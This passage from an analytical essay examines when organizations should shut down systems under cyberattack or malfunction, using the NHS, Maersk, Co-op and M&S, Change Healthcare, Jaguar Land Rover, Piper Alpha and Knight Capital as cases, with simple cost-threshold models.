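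Smart's most far-reaching proposal was that NHS Digital should eventually be able to isolate an organization, a service or a whole part of the country to contain a virus. This would let a national body halt systems in hospitals it does not run, a step towards the single national switch-off that Ireland's health service ordered in 2021. It could work much faster than persuading trusts individually, but a technician in a national office may not know which operations a hospital has under way. Smart wanted the power used only in exceptional circumstances and after consulting local leaders. If those leaders have turned off their email, consulting them could take up much of the time the power was meant to save.

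The NHS also began replacing N3 with a network run by several suppliers. Shaw told the Public Accounts Committee that a mass attack would then reach only the organizations on an affected supplier's network.

The early tests of these changes were easy. Shaw said that NotPetya and a later attack, Bad Rabbit, used the same weaknesses as WannaCry but affected no health organizations, and he credited the repairs made after May 2017. That is some evidence of better patching, although the NHS may have had little exposure to either attack. It is not evidence of better coordination, because no trust had to decide whether to switch anything off. In 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which ran blood tests for London hospitals, caused serious disruption, but a failed supplier is a different problem from dozens of trusts deciding separately whether to disconnect.

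## How long does it take to stop a system?

Maersk needed more than two hours to take its global network offline during the NotPetya attack on 27 June 2017, even though it was a single company with a central IT department. The NHS had the added problem of 236 trusts deciding separately whether to disconnect. The fullest account of the Maersk shutdown is Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (WIRED, 2018). Much of it rests on anonymous recollections, because Maersk's executives declined to comment officially and most of the employees and customers who spoke to Greenberg feared the consequences of speaking publicly.

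### From one computer in Odessa

NotPetya reached Maersk through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that nearly everyone who filed taxes in Ukraine used. In the spring of 2017 Russian military hackers took over the update servers of the small family firm that made it, which gave them a hidden way into every computer running the program. In June they used this access to release NotPetya. A finance executive at Maersk's Ukrainian business had asked for M.E.Doc to be installed on a single computer in Odessa, and NotPetya got into Maersk's network through that computer.

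NotPetya spread between computers in two ways. EternalBlue, a tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency, let it run on Windows computers that lacked a particular update. Mimikatz, which a French researcher had written as a demonstration, pulled passwords from a computer's memory, and NotPetya used them to enter other computers, including fully updated ones. Installing updates therefore gave Maersk less protection than it would have given the NHS against WannaCry.

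NotPetya encrypted the part of the disk that a computer needs to find its operating system. The ransom demand was a ruse, since no key existed to reverse the encryption. Staff would have to rebuild any machine they did not disconnect in time.

### Two hours of unplugging

That afternoon, employees at Maersk's headquarters in Copenhagen began bringing locked laptops to the IT help desk. Across the street, an IT administrator whom WIRED calls Henrik Jensen saw his computer restart by itself, then watched the other screens in the office go black one after another. Within half an hour, people were running down corridors, shouting to colleagues to switch off their computers or unplug them from the network. IT workers disconnected machines in the middle of meetings. The malware had disabled the key-card gates, so staff jumped over them to warn the rest of the building.

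Greenberg does not name anyone who ordered the whole network shut down. The halt may have begun as hundreds of small shutdowns by people who could see what was happening around them, with a company-wide instruction coming later. Maersk told investors that it acted "immediately", which could fairly describe when its staff started, but they took much longer to finish.

The clock times are approximate. Jim Hagemann Snabe, Maersk's chair, said a phone call about the attack woke him in California at 4 am, 1 pm in Copenhagen. At about 3 pm, an executive told Jensen's team to go home. If the disconnection started around the time of Snabe's call, it would have ended at about 3 pm or a little later. Colonial's staff, by contrast, took about fifteen minutes to close their pipeline.

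WIRED gives no reason for the two hours, but Maersk's size and geographic spread probably account for much of it. The company had 574 offices in 130 countries, and its central IT department was in England. People running down corridors can warn colleagues in the same building, but not those on another continent. The desk phones also depended on the network, so each disconnection cut off phones that staff could have used to tell others to disconnect.

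Maersk's network also had too little segmentation, the internal barriers that let staff cut off one part from the rest. In 2016, IT executives had warned that malware could spread widely from a single entry point, and had pushed for a redesign. The company approved the redesign and budgeted for it. But the most senior IT managers' bonuses did not depend on completing it, and they never carried it out. With better barriers, staff might have closed a few links between regions first and dealt with individual computers afterwards.

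### What Maersk lost

At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Snabe said that Maersk had rebuilt its entire network of 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. These are the numbers of machines Maersk rebuilt, though people often mistake them for the numbers NotPetya destroyed. Some of the 45,000 PCs may have been healthy, because Maersk confiscated all older equipment at its recovery centre in Maidenhead in case it reinfected the new systems. Ten days also understates how long the recovery took. According to WIRED, Maersk could begin returning computers to most of its staff only after about two weeks, and some people worked on the rebuild for close to two months.

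The most serious loss was the domain controllers, the servers that hold a map of the network and determine which users can reach which systems. Maersk had about 150. Each copied its data to the others, so the company had not kept a separate backup. NotPetya wiped every one that was connected, and the two hours Maersk spent disconnecting its network did not save any of them. The only one left was in Ghana, where a power cut had knocked it offline before the attack. The Ghana office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, and none of its staff had a British visa, so one of them flew to Nigeria and handed a hard drive to a colleague who took it to London.

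At 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals, gates and cranes stopped working and lorries queued outside. The ships' computers were not infected, but the terminals had lost the software that read the ships' cargo lists. WIRED reports that the terminals took more than a week to work anything like normally, whereas Maersk had all of them operating again by the Sunday, five days after the attack. Both may be true, because a terminal can reopen before it is running well.

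By November, Maersk had raised the lower end of its cost estimate from $200 million to $250 million and left the upper end at $300 million. In its third-quarter announcement, reproduced in CILT(UK)'s *A.P. Møller*, the company attributed most of this to its container line and to business in July and August. Most of the employees Greenberg spoke to suspected even the new estimate was too low. The estimate also leaves out losses that Maersk did not reimburse. The head of a truckers' association in New Jersey estimated those losses at tens of millions of dollars for trucking businesses alone.

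### When is two hours too slow?

A simple model shows how much the answer depends on the speed of the malware. Suppose NotPetya started on one machine and the number of infected machines doubled every *d* minutes. After *t* minutes, 2^(*t*/*d*) machines would be infected, up to the 45,000 available. The table gives the number infected if staff disconnected everything at once after half an hour, an hour or two hours.

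| Doubling interval | Stop at 30 minutes | Stop at 60 minutes | Stop at 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 1,024 | all 45,000 | all 45,000 |
| 8 minutes | about 13 | about 181 | 32,768 |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 16 | 256 |

If the number of infected machines doubles every three minutes, NotPetya infects every machine in about 46 minutes, so a disconnection that takes two hours saves none of them. One that takes an hour also saves none, but one that takes half an hour saves almost 98%. If the number doubles every fifteen minutes, a two-hour disconnection saves nearly all the machines. A two-hour disconnection starts to save machines when the doubling interval is just under eight minutes, and near that interval most of the damage happens in the second hour.

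These intervals are assumptions, because WIRED gives no rate of spread inside Maersk. Malware also slows down as it spreads, because more of its attempts reach machines it has already infected. A standard adjustment for this reduces the growth rate in proportion to the share of machines infected. With that adjustment and an initial doubling time of three minutes, NotPetya would infect about half the machines in 46 minutes and 99% in 66, so a two-hour shutdown would still be too slow. With an initial doubling time of eight minutes, the adjustment lowers the number of machines infected at two hours from about 33,000 to about 19,000.

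A more worrying simplification is that the model measures time from the first infection. Maersk's staff could not start disconnecting until they saw something wrong, and by then NotPetya had probably spread well beyond one machine. Craig Williams of the security company Cisco told WIRED, "By the second you saw it, your data center was already gone." If NotPetya had infected 1,000 machines when the disconnection began, it would have reached all 45,000 in about 82 minutes, even if infections doubled only every fifteen minutes.

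The evidence from Ukraine also points to rapid spread. The security firm ISSP found that NotPetya took 45 seconds to bring down a large bank's network and 16 seconds to infect part of a major transit hub. Maersk's offices were much further apart, so its global network may well have lasted longer, but the loss of every connected domain controller suggests it didn't last two hours. The 59 terminals that escaped the worst disruption are evidence of slower spread. They may have survived because someone disconnected them in time, or because they used different systems.

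The dramatic disconnection probably saved less than it seemed to, but staff were still right to try. They couldn't know how fast NotPetya was spreading, and unplugging a computer that was about to fail anyway did almost no harm. ISSP's founder spent that day telling executives to unplug their networks without hesitation, even if it meant shutting down the whole company, but many had already waited too long.

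### Two British retailers in April 2025

Nobody can react fast enough to stop malware that spreads through a network in under a minute, but human intruders often spend hours or days inside a network before they release ransomware, which gives the victim time to act if it notices them. Two British retailers, the Co-op and Marks & Spencer (M&S), had this chance within days of each other in April 2025, and the same criminals claimed responsibility for both attacks.

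Intruders got into M&S's systems on 17 April by impersonating someone with access, and a third party was also involved. Archie Norman, the company's chairman, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee (2025) that M&S discovered them late in the afternoon of 19 April, Easter Saturday, and held its first crisis meeting at 10 pm. M&S told the public the following Tuesday. When an MP asked when the company had shut down its website, Norman instead gave the dates on which it had told the authorities. According to ICAEW's *What to learn from the M&S and Co-op cyber attacks*, M&S announced on 25 April that it was suspending online orders, six days after discovering the intruders.

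That same day, someone impersonated a Co-op employee, answered the security questions and had that employee's account reset. The impersonator began misusing it about an hour later. Rob Elsey, the Co-op's chief digital and information officer, told the same sub-committee that automatic defences restricted the account and alerted staff within minutes.

The Co-op then halted its systems in stages. Staff spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts, and on Sunday 27 April they restricted remote access. On Thursday 1 May they saw software inside the network trying to contact the attackers' website, apparently to fetch the ransomware. The defences blocked addresses on a list of known hostile ones. But with some 4,000 attempts a minute, Elsey could not be sure the list covered every address, so the company stopped all communication in that part of the network. Dominic Kendal-Ward, the Co-op's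 general counsel, seemed to date this step to Friday 2 May.

So it is only partly true that the Co-op disconnected early. It restricted remote access two days after the first alert, and the larger halt came after about a week. But the decision came about a day after staff saw the software calling out, and before any ransomware ran. Elsey may also have left out a step. He described the effect of the Sunday restrictions as minor, but by early Thursday morning RTÉ's *Co-op latest British retailer to be hit by cyber attack* (2025) reported that the company had shut down some back-office and call-centre operations.

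In messages quoted in the BBC's *'They yanked their own plug'*, the criminals complained that the Co-op had taken its systems offline before they could infect it with ransomware. They are hardly reliable, and their boast that they had spent "a while" in the network contradicts Elsey's account of an hour. But they trade on a reputation for causing damage, so they had little reason to invent a failure. Neither side's account can rule out that the automatic blocking might have been enough by itself.

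M&S says that it halted its systems too. Its corporate affairs director, Victoria McKenzie-Gould, told MPs that the company "chose to take the systems down" and that more than half were unaffected even at the height of the attack. In this case, though, the attackers seem to have released their ransomware before the company could stop them. The evidence for this is thinner than the many confident retellings suggest. A trade-journal article, *Scattered Spider and DragonForce Collaborate* (2025), states that the attackers encrypted M&S's servers, but Norman told MPs only that the systems were already compromised by the time the attackers made contact, about a week after getting in.

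| | Co-op | M&S |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to discovery | about an hour | two days |
| Known halts | remote access, 27 April; one part of the network, 1 or 2 May | online orders, 25 April; internal systems, dates not public |
| Ransomware | did not run | reportedly encrypted servers |
| Main outage | about two weeks for back-office systems | over six weeks for online orders |
| Company's estimate of lost profit | £107 million | about £300 million before insurance and savings |

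The Co-op kept the block in place for about a week while it rebuilt roughly 40 important pieces of equipment, and restored service after about 14 days. Its shops, payments and online business kept running, though its depots went back to working manually. Its legal services business suffered more because staff there logged in through the remote access that the Co-op had restricted. That business stopped taking new clients. The halt did not prevent the attackers from copying members' names, contact details and dates of birth.

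M&S resumed online orders on 10 June, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Insurance Journal's *M&S First-Half Profit Hammered by Impact of Cyber Hack* (2025) reports that click and collect was unavailable for nearly four months. Norman said each week without online trading cost about £10 million in profit.

In an unaudited trading update, the Co-op (2026) estimated that restricting its own systems had reduced revenue by £285 million and profit by £107 million, of which £21 million was one-off costs. Maersk and the NHS published no figure for the losses caused by halting their systems. Even the Co-op's figure probably includes the cost of some work that the break-in would have required anyway.

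M&S's adjusted profit fell by about £210 million, from £881.1 million to £671.4 million, according to its *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026). Without £100 million of insurance money, the drop would have been about £310 million. This is close to the company's original estimate of its loss, £300 million, although taxes, food sales and much else also changed that year. Adjusted profit also excludes £131.3 million of costs from the attack.

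On these figures M&S lost about three times as much as the Co-op, or more if M&S's separate costs are included. The difference can't be credited simply to the Co-op's earlier halt, because the companies sell different things in different ways and M&S had much more to lose from the same outage. About a third of M&S's clothing and homeware sales were online, while the Co-op sells mainly through shops. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which assesses the severity of British cyberattacks, also pointed to M&S's own-brand products, whose suppliers could not easily sell them elsewhere. The Centre found that daily spending fell by 22% at M&S at the worst point and by 11% at the Co-op over the first 30 days, according to CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2*.

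The Co-op may also have had some warning. Elsey said his team did not know the details of the M&S attack when its own began, but Kendal-Ward said they knew from the media that M&S was in trouble. News of empty shelves at M&S may have made them take a strange login more seriously.

The effect of the halt is hardest to separate from the effect of how the two networks were designed. The Co-op had divided its network so that it could shut one part while its tills and website kept working. M&S had a mixture of old and new systems that were harder to separate. A company that can stop one part of its network loses less by doing so, and can justify acting on weaker evidence. The Co-op's design may therefore have both encouraged the halt and kept the losses small, and two companies are too few to tell how much the design and the halt each contributed.

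## How does dependence change the decision?

The Co-op could close one part of its network while its tills kept working. Many organizations cannot halt a system with so little disruption. Change Healthcare handles a large share of medical billing in the United States, and its parent company disconnected it in February 2024. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shut down its systems around the start of September 2025. Both halts did great harm to outsiders. A simple calculation helps show why heavy dependence did not prevent them.

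### When a halt is worth its cost

At Colonial, a one percent chance of intruders justified a halt only if the harm it prevented was more than a hundred times the harm it caused. In general, if a halt costs *C* and completely prevents a loss *L* that would otherwise occur with probability *p*, it is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. The table applies this rule to an imaginary hospital, with costs in millions of pounds.

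| Hospital's position | Cost of halt, *C* | Loss prevented, *L* | Halt if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can switch to paper records | 15 | 300 | 5% |
| Paper records no longer work | 150 | 300 | 50% |
| Same, but an attack would also do more harm | 150 | 600 | 25% |

Without a fallback, the hospital's staff need to be ten times as sure before they switch the system off. But a successful attack would also do more harm, because staff would have no paper records to turn to if malware destroyed the system. In the third row, this greater harm halves the threshold. Dependence can therefore raise or lower the threshold, depending on whether it increases *C* or *L* by the larger proportion.

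Dependence doesn't change the threshold when the only harm from an attack is a longer outage of the same system. Suppose hospital staff are choosing between a certain one-week halt and a possible twenty-week failure. With paper records, each week offline does 15 units of harm, so *C* is 15, *L* is 300 and the threshold is 5%. Without them, each week does 150 units of harm, so *C* is 150, *L* is 3,000 and the threshold is still 5%, because it depends only on the two lengths of time. Dependence raises the threshold when the feared loss is mostly something else, such as stolen data, which does about the same harm whether or not the hospital has a fallback.

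### Waiting to find out more

Staff can also investigate before they decide. Suppose they think a suspected attack is 60% likely to be real, and that an hour's work would show whether it is. If they halt at once, they are certain to suffer the losses from halting, *C*. If they wait, they suffer *C* only if the attack is real, but then they also suffer the damage done during the hour, *D*.

With *C* at 150, waiting has an expected cost of 90 plus 60% of *D*, which is less than the cost of halting at once if *D* is below 100. With *C* at 15, waiting is better only if *D* is below 10. In general, waiting is better when *pD*, the expected damage from the delay, is less than (1 − *p*)*C*, the expected saving from not halting over a false alarm. An organization that depends heavily on a system therefore has more to gain from checking first.

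The damage done in an hour varies widely. NotPetya could ruin a network in less time than a meeting takes, whereas the Co-op had about a week between its first alert and its largest halt. In practice, investigators also rarely settle anything in an hour.

If a system restarts quickly, staff can stop it and investigate while it is off, and a false alarm causes only a short interruption. This option is much less useful for a system that takes weeks to restart.

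### When somebody else pays

The calculation so far counts everyone's losses, but the person deciding may care mainly about their own organization's. Suppose a company would bear all of *L* but only a tenth of *C*, with its customers bearing the rest. In the second row of the table, its private threshold is 15/300, or 5%, when it should be 50%, so it will halt far too readily. If a company would instead bear all of *C* but only a tenth of *L*, its threshold in the first row rises from 5% to 50%, and it will keep running the system when it should stop.

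If the company bears the same share of the harm from halting as of the harm from continuing, the shares cancel out when it compares the two, and it halts at the right point even if most of the harm falls on other people. But it still has too little reason to prepare for a halt. Suppose a fallback costs 40 and would reduce everyone's losses by a total of 60. A company that bears half the losses would save only 30, so it won't pay for the fallback, and the next halt will hurt outsiders more than it needed to.

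### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare carries claims and payments between doctors, pharmacies, hospitals and insurers. According to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Survey*, it handled 15 billion transactions a year and touched one in three patient records. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, also runs the largest US health insurer.

In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024), UnitedHealth's chief executive told the Senate Finance Committee that criminals got in on 12 February with compromised login details, through a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. They moved through the network, copied data, and on the morning of 21 February released ransomware that encrypted Change's systems. UnitedHealth didn't know how they had entered, and it "immediately severed connectivity" with Change's data centres to stop the infection from spreading.

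Witty called the shutdown "extremely disruptive" but "the right thing to do". He did not say who ordered it or when, but he said the decision to pay a ransom was his own, as Colonial's chief executive had said of Colonial's payment.

The hospitals had poor fallbacks. The American Hospital Association (2024) heard from about 1,000 of them between 9 and 12 March, nearly three weeks into the outage. Of these, 94% reported a financial impact and 74% an impact on patient care. In many cases, patients waited because insurers could not process the approvals their treatment required. Becker's Hospital Review's *94% of hospitals take financial hit from Change hack* adds that 67% found it difficult or very difficult to switch to another clearinghouse (a company that does the same kind of work as Change). Most were using workarounds, but 81% said these had been only somewhat successful and 11% said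 they had failed.

More than 80% of the hospitals said the attack had affected their cash flow, and nearly 60% of those put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more. If those answers were accurate, the hospitals in the survey were together missing roughly $450 million a day. Much of this money was late rather than lost, but a hospital with small reserves can run out of cash while it waits. The true average effect was probably lower, because the association represents hospitals and was seeking help for them, and hospitals in trouble had more reason to reply.

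UnitedHealth bore some of the cost. Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk* (2024) reported that the attack could reduce its profit by as much as $1.6 billion that year. By 26 April the company had advanced healthcare providers more than $6.5 billion in early payments and interest-free loans, and had sent some of Change's work to competitors. These measures reduced the cost of the halt after it had begun, a possibility the simple model does not account for.

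They also showed that UnitedHealth did not fully know what providers needed. Witty admitted that some of its early estimates were too low because it could not see the claims providers sent through other channels. If UnitedHealth could not measure the harm to hospitals weeks later, it can hardly have known *C* on the morning of the attack.

Witty told the senators that the disconnection "worked", since nobody had found any sign of the malware outside Change. Colonial had weaker evidence for its similar claim, because in Change's case ransomware had already run inside the network and the intruders had spent nine days moving around it. But the malware may not have been able to spread beyond Change even without the disconnection.

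### Jaguar Land Rover

JLR employs about 34,000 people in Britain, and its suppliers employ around 120,000 more. On 2 September 2025, JLR announced in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) that it had responded to a cyberattack by "proactively shutting down our systems". The shutdown had probably begun earlier, because staff at the Halewood plant near Liverpool received an email early on Monday 1 September telling them not to come in, according to The Record's *Jaguar Land Rover ‘severely disrupted’ by cybersecurity incident*. JLR has not published when the shutdown was ordered. JLR probably made the decision itself, since its parent company, Tata Motors, told MPs that JLR had full operational autonomy, as summarized in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Tata relating to the impact of the cyber attack* (2025).

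Limited production resumed on 8 October, after about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) estimated that each week of the stoppage cut production at JLR's UK factories by nearly 5,000 vehicles and cost the company £108 million in lost profit and fixed costs. Five weeks at that rate comes to £540 million. The Centre also assumed a steady recovery from 8 October to early January. If output started from close to zero, JLR would have lost an average of half its normal production over those thirteen weeks, which comes to about £700 million at the same rate. A slow restart can cost more than the stoppage itself, so counting only the days when the factory is shut will badly underestimate *C*.

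The Centre estimated a loss of £1.9 billion to the whole UK economy, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and estimated that more than 5,000 organizations were affected. The estimate dates from October, before the recovery was complete, and relies partly on anecdotal information. It also leaves out JLR's foreign factories and suppliers. The figure covers the attack as well as the halt, because the Centre could not tell how much JLR would have lost by keeping its systems on.

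It is uncertain how much of this cost fell on outsiders. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR Cyberattack* attributes more than half of the £1.9 billion to JLR and the rest to its supply chain. But *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director of the FBI's cyber division, who put the cost to JLR at about $350 million in its 2026 financial year. That is about a seventh of the national total. Kaiser's figure may include only the direct costs of the attack and not the lost profit on cars that JLR never built, which would explain most of the difference.

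JLR's shutdown hurt suppliers whether or not malware reached their own systems. JLR has nearly 1,000 direct suppliers, which rely on thousands more, and when it stopped ordering parts, some of them cut pay or laid off staff. At least one borrowed money against a personal guarantee. The shutdown also delayed payment for parts JLR had already received, and JLR did not announce until 25 September that it had restored enough invoicing capacity to start clearing the backlog. A supplier with two weeks of cash can survive a one-week halt almost unharmed but go bankrupt in a five-week one, so the harm to outsiders can grow much faster than the length of the outage.

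Three days later the government announced that it would guarantee a commercial loan of up to £1.5 billion to JLR, repayable over five years. Such guarantees typically cover up to 80% of the lender's risk, according to the UK Government's *Government backs Jaguar Land Rover with £1.5 billion loan guarantee*. The guarantee made borrowing cheaper or easier for JLR but did not remove its losses, since JLR would still have to repay the loan and paid the state a premium. It came four weeks after the halt, so it is unlikely to have influenced the decision to stop.

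The government's loan guarantee for JLR could influence a later decision to halt. A large manufacturer that expects similar help has less to fear from a halt, and less reason to spend money on making halts cheaper. JLR had requested the guarantee and could choose when to draw on the loan, according to a summary of business secretary Peter Kyle's letter in Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to the loan guarantee* (2025). Kyle argued, plausibly, that helping JLR was faster than helping its smaller suppliers separately. But the suppliers could count on much less, because this approach left them relying on JLR to pass the money on. In March 2026 an MP was still asking how much of the money had reached suppliers, in a written question published in Parallel Parliament's *Jaguar Land Rover* (2026).

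### What made the threat certain enough?

UnitedHealth had much stronger evidence of danger than Colonial, which only suspected that its pipeline's computers were at risk. Ransomware had encrypted Change's systems, so UnitedHealth knew that intruders were inside and able to do serious damage, but it did not know how much further they could get.

It is less clear what evidence JLR had before it shut down. Muncaster reports that the attackers used a new kind of ransomware and that, within the first 24 hours, they told JLR's security chief at the time, Ashish Shrestha, not to involve the police. If JLR saw the ransomware or received that message before it shut down, it had little reason to doubt that the attack was real, but the time of neither event is public. Microsoft reportedly raised the alarm with JLR as well, but InternetUA's *Найдорожча кібератака в історії Британії* (2026), a Ukrainian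 summary of a *New York Times* investigation, says Microsoft told JLR who was probably responsible, which could have happened after the halt.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre suggested that JLR's decision to shut down was a sign of a significant risk to its operational technology. It may have been, but that inference cannot also justify the decision, because JLR's managers might have feared a danger that was not there. The Centre noted that the restart in early October made it less likely that the factory systems had been seriously damaged.

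The chance that a halt prevents the loss, *p*, depends on whether intruders are present, whether the harm would spread and whether the halt would contain it. If someone is 95% sure of an intrusion, thinks it has a 50% chance of spreading and gives the halt a 60% chance of containing it, *p* is about 29%. That is high enough to justify a halt in the third row of the table but not in the second.

The two outages also did so much damage that the decisions look harder than they were. *C* should include only the damage that the halt added to what the attack had already done. The ransomware had made at least part of Change's network unusable, and UnitedHealth would have had to rebuild that part whatever it decided. Disconnecting the rest stopped some services that still worked, but Witty did not say how many. If they were few, the halt itself caused only a small fraction of the harm to hospitals.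 The same may be true of JLR, though it is harder to judge because the company has not said which systems the attackers disabled.

Much of the loss that both companies feared would also have come from an outage, so the effect of dependence cancels out, because it raises the cost of halting and of carrying on alike. On the Centre's figures, a week's stoppage cost JLR £108 million whether JLR or the attackers caused it. Had JLR's managers seen a 50% chance of the attackers disabling the factories, a one-week halt would have been worthwhile if it avoided more than two weeks of forced closure. At a 10% chance, it would have had to avoid more than ten weeks. These probabilities are invented, but the calculation shows how a very expensive halt can make sense on moderate evidence. The same reasoning applies to suppliers, who lose orders whoever stops the factory.

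JLR then had to keep deciding whether to stay closed. On 23 September, knowing far more than it had on the first day, it extended the pause in production to 1 October. Shrestha told Muncaster that his team took its time so that the attackers could not strike again. That aim supports a slow restart, but each extra week is harder to justify than the first if the risk is falling while suppliers are running out of money.

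The model fits both cases, but this supports it only modestly. Nobody has published *p* or *L* for either company, and almost any halt looks sensible if we assume high enough values. The comparison also leaves out organizations that kept a dangerous system running. If heavy dependence usually stops people from halting, these two companies would be exceptions.

### Does anyone calculate in a crisis?

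One objection is that staff facing a ransom note do not calculate expected costs. Witty described responding immediately, without knowing how the attackers had got in, and did not mention weighing the cost to hospitals against the danger. Colonial's supervisor had a rule to follow and, as far as anyone has said, made no such calculation. People under pressure probably respond to whatever is most vivid to them. At Change that would have been the ransomware, because the hospitals' unpaid bills had not yet begun to accumulate.

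The objection is largely right about what people do, but someone can do the calculation months earlier and turn it into an instruction. The threshold then determines how many false alarms to tolerate. At a threshold of 5%, a hospital should accept up to 19 needless halts for each one that prevents the loss. At 25% it should accept up to three, and at 50% only one. Its planners can check how often a particular warning has turned out to be real and write a rule such as "if two servers are encrypted, disconnect the data centre", so that the person on duty only has to recognize the warning.

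Planning ahead also gives outsiders a chance to be heard. The year before the attack, UnitedHealth could have asked thousands of hospitals how long their cash would last and encouraged those with no second clearinghouse to find one. It could not have done this on the morning of the attack. According to American Hospital Association material on the attack, the harm varied with a hospital's cash reserves, its reliance on Change and whether it had another supplier. A hospital can find out all three in advance.

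Written rules have weaknesses too. The most serious attacks are rare, so planners may have no record of false alarms and may have to guess at *L*. A company that writes its own rule may leave out costs that fall on others, so there is reason to show the rule to a regulator or major customers first. A threshold also goes out of date when the fallback does. If Colonial had set a threshold when many of its staff could run the pipeline by hand, that threshold would be based on too low a cost once those staff had retired. Planners can guard against this by testing the fallback regularly and recalculating the threshold when the fallback fails a test.

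## When do organizations keep a dangerous system running?

Nearly every organization described so far, including UnitedHealth and JLR, eventually stopped its system. Studying only completed halts misses the cases where people should have stopped a system and didn't. Those cases have no shutdown order, so researchers can't date the decision or measure how long it took. Official inquiries into disasters record some of them, but the investigators know the outcome, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were at the time.

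People may fail to halt a dangerous system because they lack the authority to stop it, the information that it is dangerous, or the means to stop it. They may also have all three but be reluctant to accept the losses from halting it. These problems need different remedies. For example, a clearer rule does little to help an operator whose alarms have failed.

### Piper Alpha's neighbours keep pumping

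At about 10 pm on 6 July 1988, an explosion hit Piper Alpha, an oil platform that Occidental operated in the North Sea. The disaster killed 167 people, including two rescuers. Piper Alpha was the hub of a network of platforms. Two others, Occidental's Claymore and Texaco's Tartan, sent their oil into the same pipeline to shore.

*Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) traces how that pipeline fed the fire. The emergency valve at Piper Alpha's end apparently did not close tightly, so some oil flowed back onto the burning platform while the other two kept pumping. The oil burned in a pool around the high-pressure gas pipes, and the pipe from Tartan burst at about 10:20. Tartan began to stop its oil production at about 10:40, and Claymore at about 11:00.

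The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) summarizes how the public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen explained the delay. Managers on the other platforms knew that Piper Alpha was in trouble but not how badly. They assumed that someone would tell them to shut down if necessary, but the explosion had knocked out Piper Alpha's radio room, so the instruction could not come from there. Nobody had trained the managers for an emergency on another platform.

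The managers of the other platforms had the means to stop their oil, since they eventually did so. It is less clear whether they had the authority. Neither account says that they lacked the right to stop their own production, but a manager who expects an order may not feel entitled to act without one. The arrangement also had a basic flaw, because the crew most likely to need help was the least able to ask for it. A rule to stop pumping whenever they lost contact with Piper Alpha would have given the managers a reason to act when it went silent.

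Macleod and Richardson think that stopping the oil sooner would probably have made a difference. They are almost certain that releasing the pressure in the gas pipes would not have, because the other platforms could not have burned off enough gas in time. They also think Piper Alpha could not have been saved after the first gas pipe burst. The managers therefore had at most twenty minutes to prevent the burst, and probably less, because oil already in the pipeline could have kept flowing for a while. That is very little time for people with no training and no contact with the platform, so the lack of preparation deserves more blame than their judgement that night.

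Evidence from Piper Alpha itself, dating from before the fire, also suggests a reluctance to bear the cost of a halt. Steve Rae, a survivor, told a workshop of the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, that the platform would normally close for three to six weeks in the summer so that staff could test its safety valves. In 1988, he said, demand for oil and the platform's cash flow were too high for Occidental to consider this, so the company tested the valves with the platform running. His account explains why a safety valve was missing from one of two important pumps on 6 July, but it is one survivor's account and doesn't prove what the company's managers were thinking.

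When the other pump failed that evening, the crew had a strong reason to start the spare. Piper Alpha, Tartan and Claymore would all have had to shut down without a working pump, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*. The inquiry concluded that the crew most likely started the spare without knowing about the missing valve, and that the resulting leak caused the first explosion.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

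Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its automated systems began making trades that nobody had asked for. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings and agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013).

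The system was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Before 1 August, a technician had missed one of its eight servers when installing new software. That server still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old program could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept trading. The router made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders.

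Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30 am. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and the old program. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Once trading began, senior staff could see shares piling up in one of the firm's accounts. Their monitoring screen showed the positions but not the limits on them, had no automatic alarm, and lagged when trading was heavy. Staff knew that something was badly wrong but not what it was, and because the account collected trades from several sources, nobody could quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

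Knight's staff could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause of the problem. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The SEC did not identify anyone at Knight who had the right to disconnect such a system alone. Staff probably lacked both the authority and the means to act, though someone did eventually stop the orders.

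Instead, staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They guessed that the new software was at fault and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly, which then began running the old program too. The guess was reasonable, because the new software had gone into full use that morning and undoing the latest change is a natural first step. Their mistake was testing it on a live system. If they had disconnected the router first, a wrong guess would have done little more than delay the repair.

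An automatic limit could have acted much sooner. The account where the shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. By the end, the firm held about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. If these built up at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. A limit that tight might have interrupted ordinary trading too often to be practical, but even a $200 million limit would have tripped within about a minute and a half. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

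The SEC's findings don't suggest that anyone at Knight kept the router running to protect the firm's income. Cost may have influenced earlier decisions about safeguards, but the SEC's account points more to a narrow response to past mistakes. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk accidentally used test data to quote real prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without broadly considering whether its other systems could also send faulty orders.

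### Ohio loses its grid

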